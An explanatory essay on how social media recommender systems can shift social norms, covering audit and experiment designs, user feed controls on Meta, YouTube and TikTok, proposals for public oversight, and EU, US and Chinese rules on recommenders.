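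Holdouts are less suited to detecting norms because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, these experiments did not estimate effects on producers or peers. Companies also have to ask the right questions. Meta has run a continuing survey asking Facebook and Instagram users whether they had encountered bullying, misinformation and other problems in the past week. A question about what users think others expect of them would be easy to add, but ranking changes seldom shift broad attitudes by more than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, so a company would need many responses to detect a change.

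### Random exposure

A platform can also show some items at random, or boost them for randomly chosen users, to learn how people respond to things the recommender would not have picked. Ordinary retraining may never reveal this, because the few reactions to a rarely shown subject can be too weak to justify changing the model. Luo and colleagues call this range of weak evidence the "inaction zone".

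On the Chinese video platform, the boost for sleep reminders ended as soon as one had appeared in a user's feed. If Luo and colleagues are right about the cause, a single boosted video was enough to move the recommender out of the inaction zone. A platform that uses random exposure only for measurement therefore has to keep the resulting data out of retraining, or the measurement will change the system.

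Outsiders usually cannot run randomised experiments on a platform, so many run simulated accounts and record what the recommender shows those accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) finds that such audits reproduce poorly and that their results soon go out of date. A system that keeps changing has to be audited for as long as people use it.

### Why impact assessments struggle with adaptive systems

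An impact assessment identifies a system's effects, judges whether they are good or bad, assigns responsibility and recommends action. Matias and Wright argue that researchers do not yet know enough to do this reliably for systems that adapt to people. They begin by naming common patterns, such as reinforcing, which makes people's behaviour more consistent with their past, and herding, which draws people towards what is already popular. The same pattern can do harm or good. On Reddit, herding spread stolen intimate photographs, but it also helped Black Lives Matter activists reach a wider public.

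These systems are hard to predict because both people and software react to any intervention. In 2012, after advocacy groups raised concerns, Instagram restricted searches for content that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. The people who promoted such content adapted and became more popular. Simulating the change first would have helped only if the simulated users had adapted in the same way.

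A company that cannot predict an algorithm's effects can still look for them after launch. This counts against an argument that Matias and Wright attribute to Facebook's Nick Clegg, that a company bears less responsibility for an algorithm's behaviour because the algorithm responds predictably to unpredictable people. Stock exchanges deal with unpredictable crashes by using circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move violently. A comparable rule for norms would need a measure that changes before the norm is firmly established.

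### An audit that could detect a shifting norm

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether retraining is making parents feel obliged to post first-day photographs with boards. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 200 towns whose residents have little contact with one another, and survey 50 parents in each. Ask how many other parents they think post such pictures, whether others expect it of them, whether they would think less of someone who didn't, and what they personally prefer.
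2. Assign the towns at random to two equal groups. In one, the platform retrains its ranking model on schedule, using only that group's data. In the other, it keeps the original model.
3. Survey a new random sample of 50 parents in each town after every retraining, and count the boards at school gates, where people who do not use the platform can also adopt the practice.
4. Stop if the share of parents who feel that others expect a board differs between the groups by more than a limit set in advance.

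Parents in the same town tend to give similar answers, so 50 answers from one town contain less information than 50 from different towns. If 5 per cent of the variation in answers lies between towns, the variance of the result is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times what it would be for unrelated people. If about 30 per cent of parents feel that others expect a board, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 1.7 percentage points. Each of six retrainings could produce a false alarm, so the limit should be about 2.64 standard errors, or 4.5 points, to keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent.

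This design would detect a norm that spreads through conversation, because whole towns share the same treatment. But without retraining, the model would also get worse at handling new kinds of post, which could affect the comparison. Stopping retraining might not undo the norm, so the surveys would have to continue after the platform restored the original model.

Consent is also a problem, because Matias and Wright want field experiments to have public consent and to involve as few people as possible, but this experiment needs entire towns. It also tests only a behaviour that someone already suspected. The platform could suggest other behaviours to test by listing the kinds of post whose reach had grown fastest, but each extra test would add a chance of a false alarm.

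### When a request conflicts with later behaviour

On 13 October 2026, Meta introduced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. Users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Instagram shows users a list of topics inferred from their activity and lets them change it. The company first tested this list on short videos in October 2025 (Social Media Today, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). On Threads, another Meta platform, people can write a public post asking the algorithm for more or less of something, but the request lasts only three days (PPC Land, *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*).

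Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, asks what happens when such an instruction conflicts with what the user does next. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness because it learned from the behaviour, not the reason for it.

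Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes one way to do this, in which a system predicts how well each item fits a written request and adds that prediction to the usual weighted score. In an invented example, a system scores videos by the predicted chance that a user will watch them, giving 0.60 to one about an illness and 0.30 to one about local news. She asks to see no more videos about the illness, and the system subtracts 0.40 from their scores, which puts the illness video at 0.20, below the local news. Then she opens a video about the illness that a relative has sent her. If this raises the predicted chance for similar videos to 0.75, they score 0.35 and return to the top, although she has not withdrawn her request.

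Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Users should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and the platform should explain what it will show instead. The platform could still adjust its response to a softer request, such as "show less", based on later behaviour. Some people want that flexibility. In *PILOT* (2025), a small study of tools for designing one's own feed, one participant wanted about 10 per cent of the algorithm to be "not really listening to me".

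### How many people use controls, and whether they work

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested YouTube's controls in August 2022 with simulated users. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then repeatedly used one method to remove recommendations on that topic. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 per cent of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage. No method significantly reduced the unwanted recommendations shown beside a video while it plays.

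In an earlier Mozilla experiment with real users, which Liu and colleagues describe, a different button, "Don't recommend channel", worked best. The two tests measured different things, since Mozilla's participants could reject any video on any subject and keep watching similar ones. Simulated accounts are also more persistent than people. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which used such accounts to test TikTok's "Not Interested" button, warns that real users may not get the same results.

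Even an effective button helps only the people who know about it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American YouTube users, and 44 per cent had never heard of the "Not interested" button. Of those who had, 83 per cent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46 per cent of the whole sample. Cunningham and colleagues report much lower figures from the platforms, with at most a few per cent of users actively using ranking controls other than following accounts. Many people have probably tried a control without using it regularly.

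Changing a default has a far larger effect than offering a setting people must switch on. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. People may care about the result but not look for the setting. In a poll by the campaign group People vs Big Tech, 77 per cent of Irish respondents supported feeds that do not use behavioural profiling by default. Letting people write requests could make controls easier to use, but in one version of the tool that *PILOT* tested, only four of ten participants wrote one, while nine used the buttons on individual posts.

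However well personal controls are designed, hiding posts does not change what other people expect, and it can make bad behaviour look more acceptable. Suppose 30 of 100 readers usually object to a certain kind of insult, and all 30 filter it out. The other 70 will then see the insult without the objections and may conclude that nobody minds.

A platform can avoid this by using a few people's feedback to change everyone's ranking. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would dislike, using feedback such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Using its predictions in the ranking reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues warn that organised groups also report or hide posts to reduce their opponents' reach, and say that some platforms therefore limit the weight of such signals. Once one user's feedback changes another's feed,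 people need a way to decide whose feedback should count.

### Bringing society into the loop

In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) explains why a human supervisor is not enough when an algorithm affects many people with different values. A pilot can notice an autopilot's errors and take responsibility for them, and everyone agrees that the plane should land safely, but people disagree about what a news feed should do for millions of readers. Society must therefore settle trade-offs between values such as privacy and security, and decide who should benefit and who should lose out. Rahwan compares the result to a social contract, which people must also be able to monitor and enforce.

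Putting people back in charge is difficult partly because lawyers and ethicists do not always express their concerns in a form that engineers can use, and engineers cannot always measure whether a system addresses them. Rahwan and his colleagues built a public survey about dilemmas for driverless cars, and it had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. A similar survey about feeds could show what people want from them, but someone would still have to decide how much a large majority may impose on a minority.

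Rahwan also notes that technology changes the values people use to judge it, as smartphones changed expectations of privacy. If a platform asks its users what its feed should favour, years of using that feed may have influenced their answers. Surveying people new to the platform would reduce this problem, though users around them may have influenced their views too.

*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes a standard that doesn't require everyone to agree. Auditors would compare each user's feed with a baseline of content the user has consented to see, such as posts from friends and followed accounts, and the feed could not depart too far from it. But on X, the algorithm led some users to follow new political accounts, and a baseline built from follows would count posts from those accounts as the user's own choice.

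### Choosing among feeds

Bluesky lets users choose among feeds that other people have built. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes tools such as Skyfeed and Graze, which let people without a company's resources build a feed from topics, keywords, authors and emotional signals. Choosing a ready-made feed takes less effort than adjusting a dozen settings, and a user who dislikes one feed can leave it without losing touch with friends. Competition between feeds should also reduce any single feed's power over behaviour, as Hardt and colleagues' theory predicts.

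The evidence so far doesn't show whether many people would switch feeds, or what would happen to norms if they did. Members of the same community could come to have very different ideas of what behaviour is normal, and be surprised by each other's reactions. Users would also need to know what a feed's builder was trying to promote.

Communities can sometimes change how an algorithm ranks content without building or choosing a new algorithm. Matias and Wright mention an experiment in which a Reddit community encouraged its members to fact-check news stories, which affected how Reddit's algorithm ranked those stories even though nobody had altered the software. It is one of the few tested remedies that work by changing the behaviour that a ranking algorithm responds to, and the people affected ran it themselves.

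### Why there may be no neutral ranking

A feed that favoured no norm would be easier to agree on, but even a chronological feed gives more space to people who post often. Giving every member equal space would correct this, but the feed would no longer show how common each kind of post is. Neither feed would show how many members approve of each kind.

A designer has to choose which facts about a group a feed should represent. Companies have a financial interest in the result, and government officials could use the choice to favour their own views. A reasonable compromise is to let users and communities choose between rules, require companies to publish the purpose of each rule, and have outsiders measure its effects. People could then see who had made the choice and argue for a different one, although no feed would be neutral.

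Cass Sunstein instead proposes a right not to be manipulated. In *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, he tells Mineo (2026) that manipulation fails to respect people's ability to make reflective choices, for instance by exploiting their focus on the short term. Such a right could cover a recommender that keeps users scrolling by provoking them. It would be harder to apply to the school photographs, because the recommender showed parents pictures they liked and the pressure came from other parents.

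### Which laws reach the loop

Several laws already regulate recommenders, but most of them affect only one part of the loop:

| Rule | What companies must do | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Explain the main ranking criteria and how users can influence them | What users know |
| Article 38 | Offer a feed that does not use profiling | The feeds of users who choose it |
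| Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from recommenders | Possibly the whole loop |
| Article 40 | Give approved researchers access to data | What outsiders can measure |
| New York and California laws of 2024 | Get a parent's consent before giving minors a feed based on their behaviour | The feeds of minors |
| China's rules of 2022 | Review their models and their effects, and let users delete the interests recorded about them | The model, its inputs and its output |

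In the EU, Articles 34, 35, 38 and 40 of the Digital Services Act apply to the largest services. The threshold for platforms is 45 million users in the EU (European Commission, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). Platforms have made an alternative to the profiled feed available, but disputes continue over how easy it is to use. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to stop Facebook and Instagram from returning users to a profiled feed after they had chosen another. In March 2026, EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, complained that YouTube makes its option counter-intuitive and difficult to find.

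European users have made more use of their right to challenge individual decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts. This right helps someone whose post a platform has wrongly removed, but parents who feel obliged to bring a board have no decision to challenge.

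The duty to assess systemic risks comes closest to addressing the loop. Companies must assess these risks every year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical effect on them, though a routine nightly retraining would be hard to describe as a new function. The listed risks include effects on public debate, elections and mental wellbeing, but not changes in what people expect of one another. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the act. If the Commission confirms this finding, it could require changes to the system itself.

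Access to data would help outsiders detect effects that companies miss. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request data that platforms do not publish. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. An audit like the one on school photographs would still need the platform's cooperation, because neither form of access lets researchers make a platform assign different feeds to different towns.

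Trattner points out that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further than the Digital Services Act's general rules on feeds. They recommend that platforms let minors reset their recommendations completely and permanently, and that minors' feedback have a lasting effect on what they are shown. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms protect minors. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could add rules on unfair personalisation for users of all ages. In 2026, Australia proposed a law that would let users opt out of recommendation algorithms.

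The American state laws restrict by default how platforms select posts for minors, which should have more effect than a setting minors must find. The start of New York's law depends on detailed rules, which the state's attorney general proposed in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court declined to block the main feed restrictions in California's law, which requires platforms to check users' ages from January 2027. Under these laws, platforms can still rank adults' feeds in the usual way, so a practice could become normal among adults and spread to their children.

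China's rules intervene most extensively in the loop. Companies must regularly review their algorithms, data and results, must not use models that lead users into addiction, and must register influential recommenders with the authorities. Users can switch off personalised recommendations. The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values and to have people intervene in prominent places such as lists of popular searches. People therefore directly oversee some of the behaviour that feeds make visible, but the state decides what should become normal, and users have no comparable power to reject its choices.
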